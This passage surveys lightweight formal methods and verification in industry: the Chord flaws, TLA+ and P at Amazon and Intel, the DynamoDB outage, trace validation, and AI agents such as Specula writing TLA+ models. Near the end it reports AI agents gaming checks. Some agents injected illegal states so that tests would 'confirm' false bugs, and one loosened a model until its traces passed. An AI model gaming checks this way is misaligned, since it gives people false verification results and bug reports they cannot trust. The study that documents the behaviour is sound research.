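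- There is at least one ring.
- There is no more than one ring.
- The ring is in identifier order.
- Every member outside the ring, such as a newcomer, has a path to it.

A Chord network can split in two. Suppose A, B, C and D form a ring, and each has pointers to the next two members. A new member then joins in each of the four gaps. Each old member updates its first pointer to its new neighbour but has not yet updated its second, so A's second pointer still leads to C. If all four new members fail, each old member falls back on its second pointer. A and C then point to each other, as do B and D, and Chord has no way to reunite the two rings. With three old members, the same events leave a single ring in the wrong order.

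Zave had to find these failures partly by hand, because a typical one took 20 events and Alloy could search only runs of fewer than five. As in the Mobile IPv6 analysis, she checked single steps from states that satisfied a proposed invariant. When a step broke the invariant, she had to judge whether the starting state could occur. She eventually worked backwards by hand from each violation to an initial state, and Alloy confirmed that the resulting run was valid. Zave wrote that lightweight modelling takes relatively little effort and no specialised knowledge of verification, which seems more plausible for writing the 100-line model than for finding the 20-event runs.

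David Wetherall called the paper controversial in the public review that accompanied it. The reviewers accepted that Zave had carefully used the designers' assumptions, but Wetherall was unsure whether the flaws mattered in practice. Real systems must survive worse faults than those in the model, and may have other ways to handle a broken ring, such as restarting isolated machines. Zave later replied that at least one published implementation retained some of the flaws and that users had reported Chord implementations to be unreliable. She did not connect any particular failure in a running network to the flaws she had found, so her work shows that the published claims were false, but not how much harm this caused.

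### Why Zave went on to a proof

In 2012, Zave combined parts of several published versions of Chord into one that "may be correct", and warned that removing the known problems did not rule out others. *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces* (Zave, 2016) described a flaw that the earlier paper had not reported. Chord started each network with a single member, the founder. If two others join, each newcomer's two-entry successor list may contain only the founder. If the founder then fails, the newcomers can't find each other.

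The repair required several changes to the protocol. Each member now fills its whole successor list at once instead of leaving places empty for later operations to fill. It also checks that another member is still running before adding a pointer to that member. Zave also specified exactly which steps happen without interruption, which the original papers had not done.

The starting network has to be larger too. If each list holds r successors, the network needs at least r + 1 principal members, which are members that no member's list skips. For example, if member 30 is principal, no list may go straight from 29 to 34. Typical lists have two to five entries, so three to six principal members are enough, even in a network of millions. According to Zave, the changes do not significantly affect Chord's efficiency, although the new starting procedure is harder to implement.

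The final invariant requires only that every successor list contain at least one running member and that there be enough principal members. All four essential properties follow from it. Zave called the search for this invariant "very long and arduous".

Alloy checked the repaired protocol with up to nine nodes and up to three successors per list. Zave wanted a result for networks of any size and wanted to understand why the protocol worked, which an exhaustive search doesn't explain. The Alloy model also left out the argument that each repair step brings the network closer to a correct ring, because it would have been awkward to check in Alloy. Zave therefore wrote an informal mathematical proof.

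The bounded checks helped Zave decide which statements were worth trying to prove, and guarded against human error in the proof. On the web page *How to Make Chord Correct*, she later corrected the published argument that successor lists stay in order. Alloy had already checked within its bounds that the lists stay in order.

Her experience also bears on the small scope hypothesis. With two successors per list, raising the number of nodes from five to six revealed many new counterexamples in draft versions of the model. Using more than six nodes or longer lists revealed no others. For the final version, the general proof gives the same result as the bounded search, so small networks were enough in this case, although stopping at five nodes would have missed many errors in the drafts.

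### Intel's cache protocol

Several engineers brought TLA+ to Intel from Compaq, where they had used it on cache protocols. As *TLA+ Use at Intel* explains, they had learned from that work that most errors in such protocols are visible in an abstract model.

Lamport's *Industrial Use of TLA+* quotes results from a 2008 paper by Robert Beers of Intel about a later project. A verification team modelled a new cache protocol before the designers had described the chip in a hardware language. The team filed 45 issues that the project tracked as problems needing special attention. One of the lead designers said the team had found "hundreds of bugs" by that stage. The figure of 45 is more reliable because it comes from the project's records, but it may leave out many minor errors, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

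Beers reported no protocol errors after that stage, in either the hardware description or the manufactured chip. The new design also had the lowest ratio of bugs to lines of hardware description. This is closer to a comparison than most companies offer, but designs vary in difficulty, and these differed in more than the verification team.

One bug in the areas the team had covered reached the manufactured chip. Beers said the team missed it because they had accepted an unfounded claim that the affected logic would never interact with certain protocols. A partial specification depends on such assumptions about what is safe to leave out, and the model checker can't test them.

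### Amazon's designs in TLA+

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes how Amazon's cloud division adopted TLA+. Chris Newcombe was dissatisfied with the bugs that persisted in systems he had designed and reviewed, but he assumed that formal methods worked only on tiny problems until Zave's study of Chord changed his mind. He tried Alloy first, but found no practical way to represent some of Amazon's data structures, such as sequences of records with many fields. TLA+ could represent these structures.

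By 2015, Amazon's engineers had used TLA+ on ten large systems. They gave details of six components:

| Component | Lines of specification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage), network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3, moving data in the background | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database), copying data between servers | 939 | 3 bugs, in runs of up to 35 steps |
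| EBS (virtual disks), managing volumes | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Lock manager, shared data structure | 223 | greater confidence, but missed a liveness bug |
| Lock manager, copying data between servers | 318 | 1 bug, and confirmation of an aggressive optimisation |

The DynamoDB case is the most informative because Tim Rath had already tried several other methods. He had tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages, and run long stress tests on real hardware. He had also written detailed informal proofs, which found several bugs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote the specification in a couple of weeks. TLC, running on ten machines, found a design error that could lose data when certain failures and recoveries happened during other work. The shortest run that showed the error had 35 steps.

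Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed this error. Rath was convinced that more reviews and tests would not have found it, and thought TLA+ had taken less time than his informal proofs. His conclusion is plausible, but nobody spent another two weeks on testing to check it. The result does show that an error may appear only in a long run, even when the model contains few servers. A search limited to short runs, such as Zave's first searches in Alloy, would have missed it.

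The engineers missed the liveness bug because they had not configured TLC to check liveness properties. Checking one would have exposed a real error, although Lamport had called these properties the least important part of a specification.

Engineers also used their models to test proposed changes before writing any code, and sometimes made optimisations they would otherwise have considered too risky. Newcombe and colleagues found that the models helped to explain the systems to new engineers as well. But TLA+ did not help to predict the sudden, lasting slowdowns that can make a service unusable without any error in its logic.

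### The move from TLA+ to P

In 2015, Newcombe and colleagues wrote that engineers at every level could learn TLA+ from scratch and get useful results in two to three weeks. Ten years later, *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* reported that many engineers struggled to learn TLA+ and become productive with it as Amazon spread formal methods beyond the first teams. Some of the early users had taught themselves on evenings and weekends, so they were probably keener than the average engineer, which may explain the difference.

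Amazon attributed the difficulty to the mathematical style of TLA+ and turned to P, a language closer to ordinary programming. A P model is a set of state machines that send one another messages. In the shared-counter example, the counter would be one machine, and each process would be another that sends it read and write requests. Most of Amazon's developers already built services that communicate this way. Amazon has developed P since 2019, and the teams behind S3, DynamoDB and several other major services use it.

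S3 had sometimes returned old data for a while after a write, so Amazon redesigned its consistency protocol to make every later read return the new data. The S3 team modelled the new protocol in P and removed several design errors early in development. The account gives no exact count and does not describe the errors, so it is weaker evidence than the 2015 table.

In 2023, Amazon added a tool called PObserve to address the model-code gap, which is any difference between the checked model and the program that runs. PObserve checks whether events logged during tests or in the live system are allowed by the P specification. It can reveal errors in code that a check of the model would miss, but only in runs that have happened.

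### Property-based testing in ShardStore

Amazon's engineers now also use "lightweight formal methods" for techniques that test the program itself. In property-based testing, a programmer states a property that should hold for every input, and a tool generates many inputs and checks the property on each. For the folder tree, the tool could generate thousands of random sequences of creating and moving folders, run each on the real file system, and check after every step that no folder contains itself. When a test fails, the tool looks for a shorter sequence that still fails, so that a person can understand it.

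*Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (2021) describes how Bornholt and colleagues applied this approach to ShardStore, the program that stores S3's data on disk. ShardStore has more than 40,000 lines of Rust. The specification is a small program called a reference model. For example, a storage system's model can keep all its data in a simple table in memory, while the real code has to organise data on disk and survive crashes. The tests run the same random operations on both programs and compare the results. The team also built tools to keep the models accurate as ShardStore changed.

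Random operations alone would rarely reach some errors, so the team added simulated hardware failures and steered the tests towards code that had not yet been run. To find errors that depend on the order of simultaneous operations, the team used Shuttle, a tool that tries different orders.

The methods stopped 16 issues from reaching production, including subtle errors in crash recovery and simultaneous operations. Two specialists in formal methods spent about nine months developing the reference models. That is less than a tenth of the effort that went into seL4's proof, for about five times as much code, but the guarantee is weaker. The tests cover only some cases, and it is hard to measure how many they miss. They also leave out the code that connects ShardStore to the rest of S3.

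In later slides, Bornholt and colleagues reported that people without formal methods expertise had written 20% of the model code, and that a third of the engineers had written new models or checks. This is good evidence that ordinary developers can maintain such specifications, which the trouble with TLA+ had put in doubt.

The wider meaning of "lightweight" includes random testing, which examines the real program but gives up the exhaustive coverage on which Jackson and Wing based their defence of partial analysis. Amazon's 2025 list of lightweight methods also includes running a distributed system in a simulator that controls every delay and failure, and feeding large numbers of random queries to a database. Some of these tests have no formal specification beyond a comparison with another version of the program, so it is debatable whether they are formal methods.

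### Google's models of known bugs

Johnson and Song (2026), in *Model Checking for Flexible Networking Protocols*, reported on protocols that route traffic across Google's global network and reroute it when demand changes, equipment fails or engineers need to do maintenance. They looked for errors caused by unclear specifications, faulty logic or unexpected interactions between systems. They built seven TLA+ models, recreated several recent bugs and verified that the fixes were correct.

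Recreating a known bug is weaker evidence than finding a new one. Someone who knows that a bug involves a late message and a restarted server will include both in the model, while an engineer starting from the design may leave one out. The models show that TLA+ can express these errors and that TLC can reach them, but not that Google's engineers would have found them in advance.

Checking the fixes is more valuable, since fixes often go wrong. Amazon's first fix to one part of S3 contained a new bug. Jason Gustafson, who modelled how the messaging system Kafka copies data, told Lamport that his first fix had a subtle error, and he doubted that anyone would have caught it until much later without the model. Johnson and Song also added a method called state projection to TLC and used it to gain confidence in how much their models covered.

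### How far to trust the reports

Lamport wrote in *Industrial Use of TLA+* that it is hard to find out how industry uses the language. Companies rarely discuss their engineering, and their specifications are almost always secret. He learned about Intel and Amazon because he had contacts there. The TLA+ Foundation now maintains an updated version and invites people to submit more examples, but engineers who found nothing with TLA+, or gave up on it after a month, have little reason to contribute. None of these accounts gives the number of failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

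One case in Lamport's collection shows that an error found in a model can also occur in the real system. David Turner's TLA+ model of the search engine Elasticsearch revealed a bug that no user had yet reported, and the developers fixed it in the next version. A user of the old version later reported a strange failure whose cause exactly matched the bug in the model.

An account from the development of the Xbox 360 suggests that formal models can find errors that tests would miss. Chuck Thacker and an intern at Microsoft used TLA+ to model how the console kept its memory consistent, and they reported a bug to IBM, which was supplying the chips. IBM first said the bug couldn't happen, but a couple of weeks later it agreed that the bug was real and that its regression tests would not have found it. Thacker said the chips would have stopped working after about four hours of use. The story comes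 to us through Thacker, but IBM's admission is more persuasive than a tool user's opinion because IBM had no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness of its own tests.

Engineers may also choose designs they already suspect, which would make the tools look better than they are. But Cheng Huang's team at Microsoft was confident that its code for a data structure was right, having reviewed it thoroughly and stress-tested it for many days. When the team modelled the data structure to practise the language, the model checker found a violation.

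These are still individual cases, and Lamport selected them. They show that model checking finds some serious errors that careful reviews and tests miss. Researchers would have to assign similar projects to different methods and follow them for years to learn how many such errors it finds, or whether spending the same money on other methods would improve reliability more. Continued use is some indirect evidence that TLA+ is useful. Engineers at Oracle have written hundreds of TLA+ specifications for dozens of cloud services, which they would be unlikely to do if most of them had proved useless.

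### Where Amazon still chose proof

Amazon's engineers decided that none of these lighter methods was enough for some components. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* gives authorisation and virtualisation as the main examples. Both are security boundaries, and the company considered a proof worth a significant investment there.

Cedar is a language for writing access rules, such as which employees can read a file. Amazon's engineers wrote an implementation in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proof, and proved that it had several security properties. Customers use a separate program written in Rust, which the engineers test by giving both programs the same inputs and comparing the answers. The proof covers only the Dafny program, so confidence in the Rust program depends partly on testing.

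Firecracker runs customers' virtual machines, which share Amazon's computers but must stay isolated from one another. Each virtual machine communicates with simulated devices, such as a network card or a disk. The code for these devices is the most complex point of contact between the customer's untrusted software and the trusted host. The engineers used a tool called Kani to prove key properties of the Rust code itself.

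Proof was chosen because these properties have to hold whatever the customer's software does. Random tests are good at finding errors that occur reasonably often, but an attacker can search for a harmful input that would almost never occur by chance and then use it repeatedly. This fits the exception Jackson and Wing made in 1996 for work where the cost of failure justifies the cost of proof.

Amazon also used proof to make code faster. Its engineers raised the throughput of the RSA encryption code for one of the company's processors by up to 94%, and used the proof assistant HOL Light to prove the optimisations correct.

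## What partial models missed

Records of failures in running systems can help reveal what the models overlooked, because users reported the failures whether or not any tool could have found them. Successes with model checking can't reveal these omissions. The failure records also provide evidence about the small scope hypothesis that did not come from searching small cases.

### Three machines and a faulty error handler

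In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues studied 198 failures in five widely used systems that store or process data on many machines: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop file system HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They picked the failures at random from serious ones that users had reported since 2010, read the discussion, code and fix for each, and reproduced 73 of them. Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or to their data.

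For each failure, they worked out the smallest number of machines, or nodes, that could produce it:

| Nodes needed | All failures | Catastrophic failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 43% |
| 2 or fewer | 84% | 86% |
| 3 or fewer | 98% | 98% |

Most of the failures happened on large clusters, where a greater variety of work and faults makes failure more likely. But three nodes were nearly always enough to cause them, given the right events in the right order. In 90% of cases, this took three or fewer events, such as starting a service, writing a file or losing contact with a node.

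This is better support for small scopes than the experiments with seeded faults, because working developers made these mistakes in concurrent systems. But three outside events can set off dozens of internal steps, so a small cluster doesn't imply a short run. A scope also restricts more than the number of nodes. One Redis failure needed more than 1,024 client connections, enough to exceed an operating system limit. The sample also leaves out failures that nobody could explain, because every report in it had led to a diagnosis and a fix.

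The causes of the catastrophic failures are less encouraging for design models. In 92% of them, the software had detected an error that need not have been fatal and then handled it wrongly. Among the other failures, the figure was only 25%. The 92% breaks down as follows:

| Fault in the error-handling code | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| It ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
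| It shut down the cluster in response to too wide a range of errors | 8% |
| It contained a programmer's note that the code was unfinished | 2% |
| It was wrong in a way specific to the system, but any test that ran it would have shown this | 23% |
| It failed in a complex situation that the developers had not anticipated | 34% |

In one case, HBase was splitting a large table. After it removed the record of the old part, a brief file system fault made the split fail. The error handler only logged the failure, so the data was lost. The developers fixed this by adding a retry. Someone modelling HBase would probably treat the split as one step, or let it fail and assume a retry. The model would then be correct even though the program lost data, because the mistake is in a few lines of error-handling code that a design model normally leaves out.

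Aspirator, a much simpler tool by Yuan and colleagues, suits such mistakes better. It scans code for three patterns of bad error handling. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems, and the developers confirmed or fixed 143 of these. Yuan and colleagues estimated that it could have prevented more than 30% of the catastrophic failures.

Design models are more useful for the complex cases. In one HDFS failure, a client with faulty memory read good copies of files and wrongly reported them to the central server as corrupt. The server accepted the reports and marked the data as unrecoverable for everyone. A model with one client and a few copies could reproduce this failure, but only if its author allowed clients to make false reports, the possibility the developers had overlooked.

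### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

Amazon's database DynamoDB was one of the successes described in the 2015 account of TLA+. In 2025, a major outage in the company's Northern Virginia region started with DynamoDB. The fault was in the automation that manages the database's entries in DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two components. A Planner regularly produces a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic. Three Enactors, each in a different group of data centres, independently apply the latest plan to DynamoDB's various addresses. Before starting, an Enactor checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. The outage began like this:

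1. One Enactor passed the check and then fell far behind.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address.
3. The second Enactor began its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. The delayed Enactor replaced the new plan with its old one at DynamoDB's main address. The check it had made at the start was now out of date.
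5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and the main address no longer led anywhere.

Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team later gave more detail in a conference talk (automatic transcript posted by Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). Only one Enactor at a time can update an address, and the delayed one had failed to get its turn several times in a row. The next plan should soon have repaired the damage. But every update also saved a pointer to the previous plan so that engineers could return to it, and the code could not handle a previous plan that no longer existed, so all further updates failed until engineers intervened. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) noted that the spare Enactors, the lock, the clean-up and the rollback pointer were all meant to make the system more reliable.

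Amazon had not modelled this component. In *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, a discussion on the TLA+ mailing list, Markus (2025) quoted a 2022 Amazon paper reporting that engineers had specified DynamoDB's core replication protocol in TLA+. Another contributor suggested that nobody expected a problem because checking DNS records and then updating them in a separate step had worked for so long. When Jackson and Wing asked engineers to choose which parts to specify, they accepted the risk that an unspecified part would fail.

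Outsiders soon reproduced the race from Amazon's description. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, used Spin with one Planner and only two Enactors. In the counterexample, the faster Enactor applies plan 4 and its clean-up deletes plans 1 and 2. The slower Enactor then applies plan 3, and the clean-up deletes that too.

*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) began with ChatGPT's translation of this model into TLA+. The translation treated all of an Enactor's work as a single step, and the race disappeared. It came back when the work was split into three steps: receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. As with the shared counter, the model had passed the check because it was too coarse. Both models were also written with hindsight, as Younas acknowledged.

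Amazon's own model gives more reason to doubt that earlier modelling would have prevented the outage. After the event, the team wrote a TLA+ model based on old design documents and code comments, with help from Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant. The original design turned out to be correct, but the code had moved away from it over the years in small implementation details. Craig Howard said that having a model from the beginning would not necessarily have helped. This does not conflict with the outside models, because they followed Amazon's description of the system as it ran in October 2025.

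The team then asked Amazon Q to compare the model with the production code. Some of the differences were harmless simplifications, such as a fixed list of plans instead of an endless supply, but others had led to the race. The engineers corrected the code and repeated the comparison before turning the automation back on.

### Metastable failures

The disruption continued after engineers repaired DynamoDB's address. EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, uses software managers that must regularly renew a lease on each physical server. These renewals depend on DynamoDB, so many leases expired during the outage. When the database returned at 2:25 a.m., the managers tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out, which added more attempts to the queue. AWS called this "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 they began limiting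 new work and restarting some of the managers to empty their queues, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again.

This looks like a metastable failure, though AWS's account does not use the term. In a metastable failure, an event such as a brief overload puts a system into a bad state, and it stays there after the event ends until someone intervenes. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* counts these failures among the most important causes of unavailability in cloud systems, and says that most systems whose clients retry after a timeout can have them.

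Suppose a server can answer 100 requests per second and receives 80. Clients wait one second for an answer, then try again, making up to three attempts. The server stalls for ten seconds. When it resumes, it works through a long queue of requests whose senders have already given up. New requests also wait more than a second, so clients send each one three times, and the server receives 240 requests per second. It works at full speed, but the queue keeps growing and no client gets an answer in time. For the queue to shrink, new requests have to fall below about 33 per second, although the server could handle 80 before the stall.

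An invariant about correct data won't detect this, because the server never gives a wrong answer. A liveness property, such as "every request eventually gets an answer in time", comes closer, but the result depends on the fairness condition. If the designer assumes that repeated attempts eventually succeed, the model always recovers. Without that assumption, it allows endless timeouts even when the server is almost idle. An ordinary TLA+ model doesn't assign speeds or probabilities to its steps, so it can't distinguish 80 requests per second from 30.

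Amazon's engineers therefore increasingly use discrete-event simulation, in which a program runs through a sequence of events with realistic delays. They can reuse some of their TLA+ and P models for this, and adding probabilities to TLC lets them estimate how long requests will take. But the company says these techniques are at an early stage and take a lot of effort to apply.

### Bugs in fully verified systems

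Full verification covers the code as well as the design, so it should prevent the kind of drift that caused the DynamoDB race. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined what can still go wrong. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and tested it with simulated network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs:

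| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the network, disk and other surroundings | 11 | Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a method of communication that can lose or duplicate messages |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool could report that an incorrect program had passed |

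Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the distributed protocols themselves, despite looking specifically for them. A year of bug reports from four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. They warned against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems had far more features and users. Still, finding none after such a long search is good evidence that the proofs worked for the parts they covered.

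Some of the other bugs resemble those in the 2014 study. If a temporary error prevented Verdi from opening its saved data when it restarted, it treated the file as missing and continued without it. The proof did not cover that code. In another case, the verified code itself crashed when a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. The code ran out of a type of memory that the proof did not account for. A search of small cases would also have missed this bug.

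IronFleet's specification did not require the program to discard duplicate requests, although users need it to. The program did discard them, but it still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they did not think the promised guarantee included it. Anyone who relied on the more common understanding of the guarantee could have got wrong results from a verified program.

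Full proof therefore shares part of the weakness of partial models, since both depend on assumptions that the analysis doesn't check. But full proof leaves much less unchecked than a design model, whose analysis doesn't cover the program at all. In the three verified systems, the bugs were in connecting parts that typically had only a few hundred lines, and a testing toolkit aimed at those parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

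### How trace validation compares a program with its model

The model-code gap can exist from the start, if programmers misunderstand the design, or develop later as they change the code. Trace validation looks for it by checking whether the specification allows what the program actually did:

1. Engineers add instructions to the program that log important events and changes to variables.
2. They run the program, usually in tests, and combine the logs from its different machines into one trace.
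3. They restrict the specification so that each step has to agree with the next entry in the trace.
4. A model checker looks for a run of the specification that matches the whole trace.
5. If there is none, the engineers examine the point where the match fails and decide whether the code, the specification or the logging is wrong.

Suppose a trace of the shared counter records only that process 1 wrote 1 and then process 2 wrote 1. The original specification allows these writes, and TLC can fill in the missing steps, in which both processes read 0 before either wrote. The trace passes even though the program has lost an update, because the design has the same error. The repaired specification, in which each process adds one in a single step, rejects the trace because the second write should have been 2. Trace validation tests whether the code agrees with the model, so engineers still have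 to check the model's own properties.

In *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (2024), Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues present tools that use TLC to check traces of Java programs against a specification. Developers can choose to log only some of the variables, and only when their values change. Cirstea and colleagues tried the method on several distributed programs and found differences between the specification and the code in every one.

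The method has also worked on a large product. In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) applied it to a 63,000-line C++ platform from Microsoft that runs applications on machines whose operators may be untrustworthy. The platform's servers keep matching copies of a log using a protocol based on Raft, a well-known design. Microsoft had changed Raft so much that the result was in effect a new algorithm without a proof. For example, the leading server sends new entries before the others have acknowledged earlier ones, and it can't tell which message a reply belongs to.

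The team adapted an existing TLA+ specification of Raft and connected it to the C++ code through trace validation. Because developers merged about 16 changes a week, the team added the checks to the automatic tests for code changes. Model checking and trace validation together uncovered six subtle bugs in the design and the code before they could affect customers. Howard and colleagues had ruled out full verification because of the upfront time and expertise it would need, and because they did not want to rewrite the platform.

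Regular checks of this kind might have exposed the drift in DynamoDB's automation, even if the race never occurred in a test. Suppose the original design repeated the age check before every update, and a later version of the code made it only once. A log that recorded each check would show the difference even in a run with no delays. Amazon has not said which details had changed, so this is only a possibility. The checks would also have needed better logs. Craig Howard said engineers had struggled to line up the timing of events across logs from three systems, because people had added entries over the years for other purposes.

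A specification that is too permissive causes a different problem. If it allowed every possible step, it would accept every trace, and checking traces against it would reveal nothing. Cheng and colleagues use AI agents to automate trace validation, and they combine it with model checking so that an agent can't get a trace accepted merely by loosening the model.

Amazon's PObserve, which compares logs with P specifications, is especially useful on live systems because customers' activity produces combinations of events that testers would not think of. Amazon describes it as a way to get more value from specifications that engineers have already written, but did not report in its 2025 account how many errors PObserve has found. Because the tool examines logs after the events they record, it could have reported, with a suitable specification, that an Enactor had deleted the plan in use, but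 only after customers had lost their connection to DynamoDB.

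## AI-written specifications and the falling cost of proof

In 1996 Jackson and Wing wrote that proof cost about ten times as much as specification, and that many projects could not afford even the specification. AI agents, models that can read files, run tools and act on the results, have since cut both costs. Experts used to take months to write a TLA+ specification of a complex program. In 2026 a system of agents wrote such specifications, checked them and reproduced the errors they exposed, for a median of $57 per program. The same year, two researchers working with agents verified an operating-system kernel in 102 days.

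### Models of the program and models of the textbook

As recently as 2025, AI models could write TLA+ but mostly failed to describe real programs with it. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, gave four AI models the code of eleven concurrent and distributed systems and asked for a TLA+ model of each. They scored the syntax, how much of the model TLC could run, how well it matched traces of the real program, and how many of the researchers' own invariants held. Claude Sonnet 4, generally the best of the four, got these scores on an easy program and a hard one:

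| Program | Syntax | Runs in TLC | Matches traces | Invariants hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system lock, 213 lines | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Raft protocol in the database etcd, 2,159 lines | 100% | 25% | 8% | 69% |

Given the same instructions, the other three AI models could not write valid TLA+ for the Raft program. Across the benchmark, the generated specifications violated 8% of the safety properties, which rule out bad states, but 42% of the liveness properties.

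The team repeated the test with newer AI models in 2026. Syntax was nearly perfect, but the leading models still averaged only about 46% on traces and 41% on invariants, according to SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*. The models tended to write the textbook version of a protocol. In ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, each server keeps only the latest vote from every other server. The specification Claude Sonnet wrote kept all the votes, as many textbook specifications do, so it could count two votes from a server that had changed its vote.

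These scores also overstate the AI models' ability. *Review SysMoBench*, a commentary by an engineer who writes TLA+ specifications, points out that people had already done most of the intellectual work. The instructions for etcd listed the actions to model and the features to leave out, such as changes in the group's membership. Jackson and Wing considered choosing what to model and what to leave out central to partial specification.

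### How Specula writes and checks a specification

Specula, which members of the same team presented in July 2026, leaves the choice to agents. It works in six stages:

1. Agents read the code, comments, tests, bug reports and change history. They write invariants and cite evidence for each.
2. They write a reference model containing the details that matter to those invariants. From it they derive smaller models of risky scenarios, for example where developers have fixed the same code several times in inconsistent ways.
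3. They add logging to the program, run it, and use trace validation to compare it with the model.
4. If a trace doesn't fit, they repair the model and check the new version against the protocol's invariants.
5. TLC searches each scenario model for violations, first breadth-first and then with random runs.
6. For each violation, an agent writes a test that takes the real program through the same events. It may add delays to control their order, but it may not put the program into an illegal state directly.

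The evidence from the first stage helps agents avoid textbook invariants that don't apply. In Raft, servers may treat an entry as committed only when a majority has saved it to durable storage. MongoDB has a setting that accepts a majority holding the entry in memory, which is faster but less safe. Specula found this decision in MongoDB's change history and wrote a weaker invariant to match.

The fourth stage guards against overfitting, in which an agent changes the model just enough to make the traces pass. While modelling the Raft code in the database Kudu, an agent let new messages overwrite the end of a server's log unconditionally. The traces then passed, but TLC found that a delayed message could delete an entry the servers had already committed. The correct repair lets a message delete only the entries that conflict with it.

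### What Specula found and where it failed

Cheng and colleagues ran Specula on 48 open-source systems and found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. They reported 89 to the developers, who have so far confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Model checking found 200 of the 249, and the median counterexample was nine steps long. The agents found the other 49 while reading the code and writing the models, much as NASA's researchers had found problems before any analysis. A complete run took between 1.4 and 9.9 hours and cost $19 to $168.

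One of the bugs was in libgomp, the library that lets programs compiled with GCC run several threads in parallel. Threads that finish early wait at a barrier for the others, and the library can wake them if more work arrives. One of the two ways of waking a thread failed to mark the work as pending, so the thread could go back to sleep and hang the program. The error had been there for at least five years. Specula found it and one other bug in about six hours of computing, and people spent another hour and a half confirming them.

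On five of the systems, Cheng and colleagues compared Specula with Claude Code, a general coding agent, both alone and with standard TLA+ tools. They also ran Specula with weaker AI models. The quality score is SysMoBench's overall score, which combines its four tests:

| Set-up | AI model | Quality of TLA+ models | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | Opus 4.8 | 81% | 2 |
| Claude Code with TLA+ tools | Opus 4.8 | 82% | 3 |
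| Specula | Opus 4.8 | 100% | 62 |
| Specula | Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 10 |
| Specula | Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 0 |

Specula cost up to 37 times as much as Claude Code alone, and the simpler set-ups didn't have the same budget, so the comparison can't show how much of Specula's result comes from its method and how much from the extra computation. The last three rows show that results also depend on the AI model. Sonnet 4.6 ran about as long as Opus 4.8 but found a sixth as many bugs.

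The agents made mistakes on every system and had to repair the model in all 48 cases, the invariants in 36 and the logging in 33. Of the violations that reached the reproduction stage, 48% were real bugs and 49% came from errors in the model or the invariants. In SONiC, a network operating system, an agent assumed that a link's two gateways are never both on standby. It needed four revisions to reach a correct rule because TLC kept finding legitimate exceptions.

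Reproducing the bugs in the real program catches most of these errors, but only if the agent follows the rules. With Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached this stage. The agents failed to reproduce 33 of them and withdrew those reports. For the other six, they broke the rules by injecting an illegal state into the running program to make the test succeed. Cheng and colleagues saw no such violations with Opus 4.8.

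A clean result from Specula doesn't guarantee that a system is free of bugs. The agents may have missed a property or failed to model behaviour that violates one, and only 0.9% of their invariants concerned liveness. Nobody knows how many bugs remain in the 48 systems, so the 249 bugs Specula found don't give a detection rate.

### Tests of what the programmer meant

Agents can also write property-based tests, which need no separate model. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an agent on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. The agent looked for properties stated in the code or documentation, tested them on generated inputs, and reviewed each failure before reporting it.

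The agent wrote 984 bug reports for $5,474. Two of the researchers examined 50 reports drawn from the top 80% by an automatic score, and judged 56% valid but only 32% worth sending to the maintainers. Maaz and colleagues therefore estimated the cost at about $10 per valid bug. If the bottom fifth, which they had not sampled, contained no valid bugs, the cost would be about $12.

One report concerned NumPy, a widely used numerical library, in which a function that should never return negative random numbers sometimes did. The maintainers accepted a fix. The agent also tested whether a function for the date of Easter always returned a Sunday, and reported years in which it didn't. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function also supports the older Julian calendar. Maaz and colleagues acknowledged that the agent can't tell a deliberate choice from a mistake. People find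 this hard too, and the two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed their verdicts.

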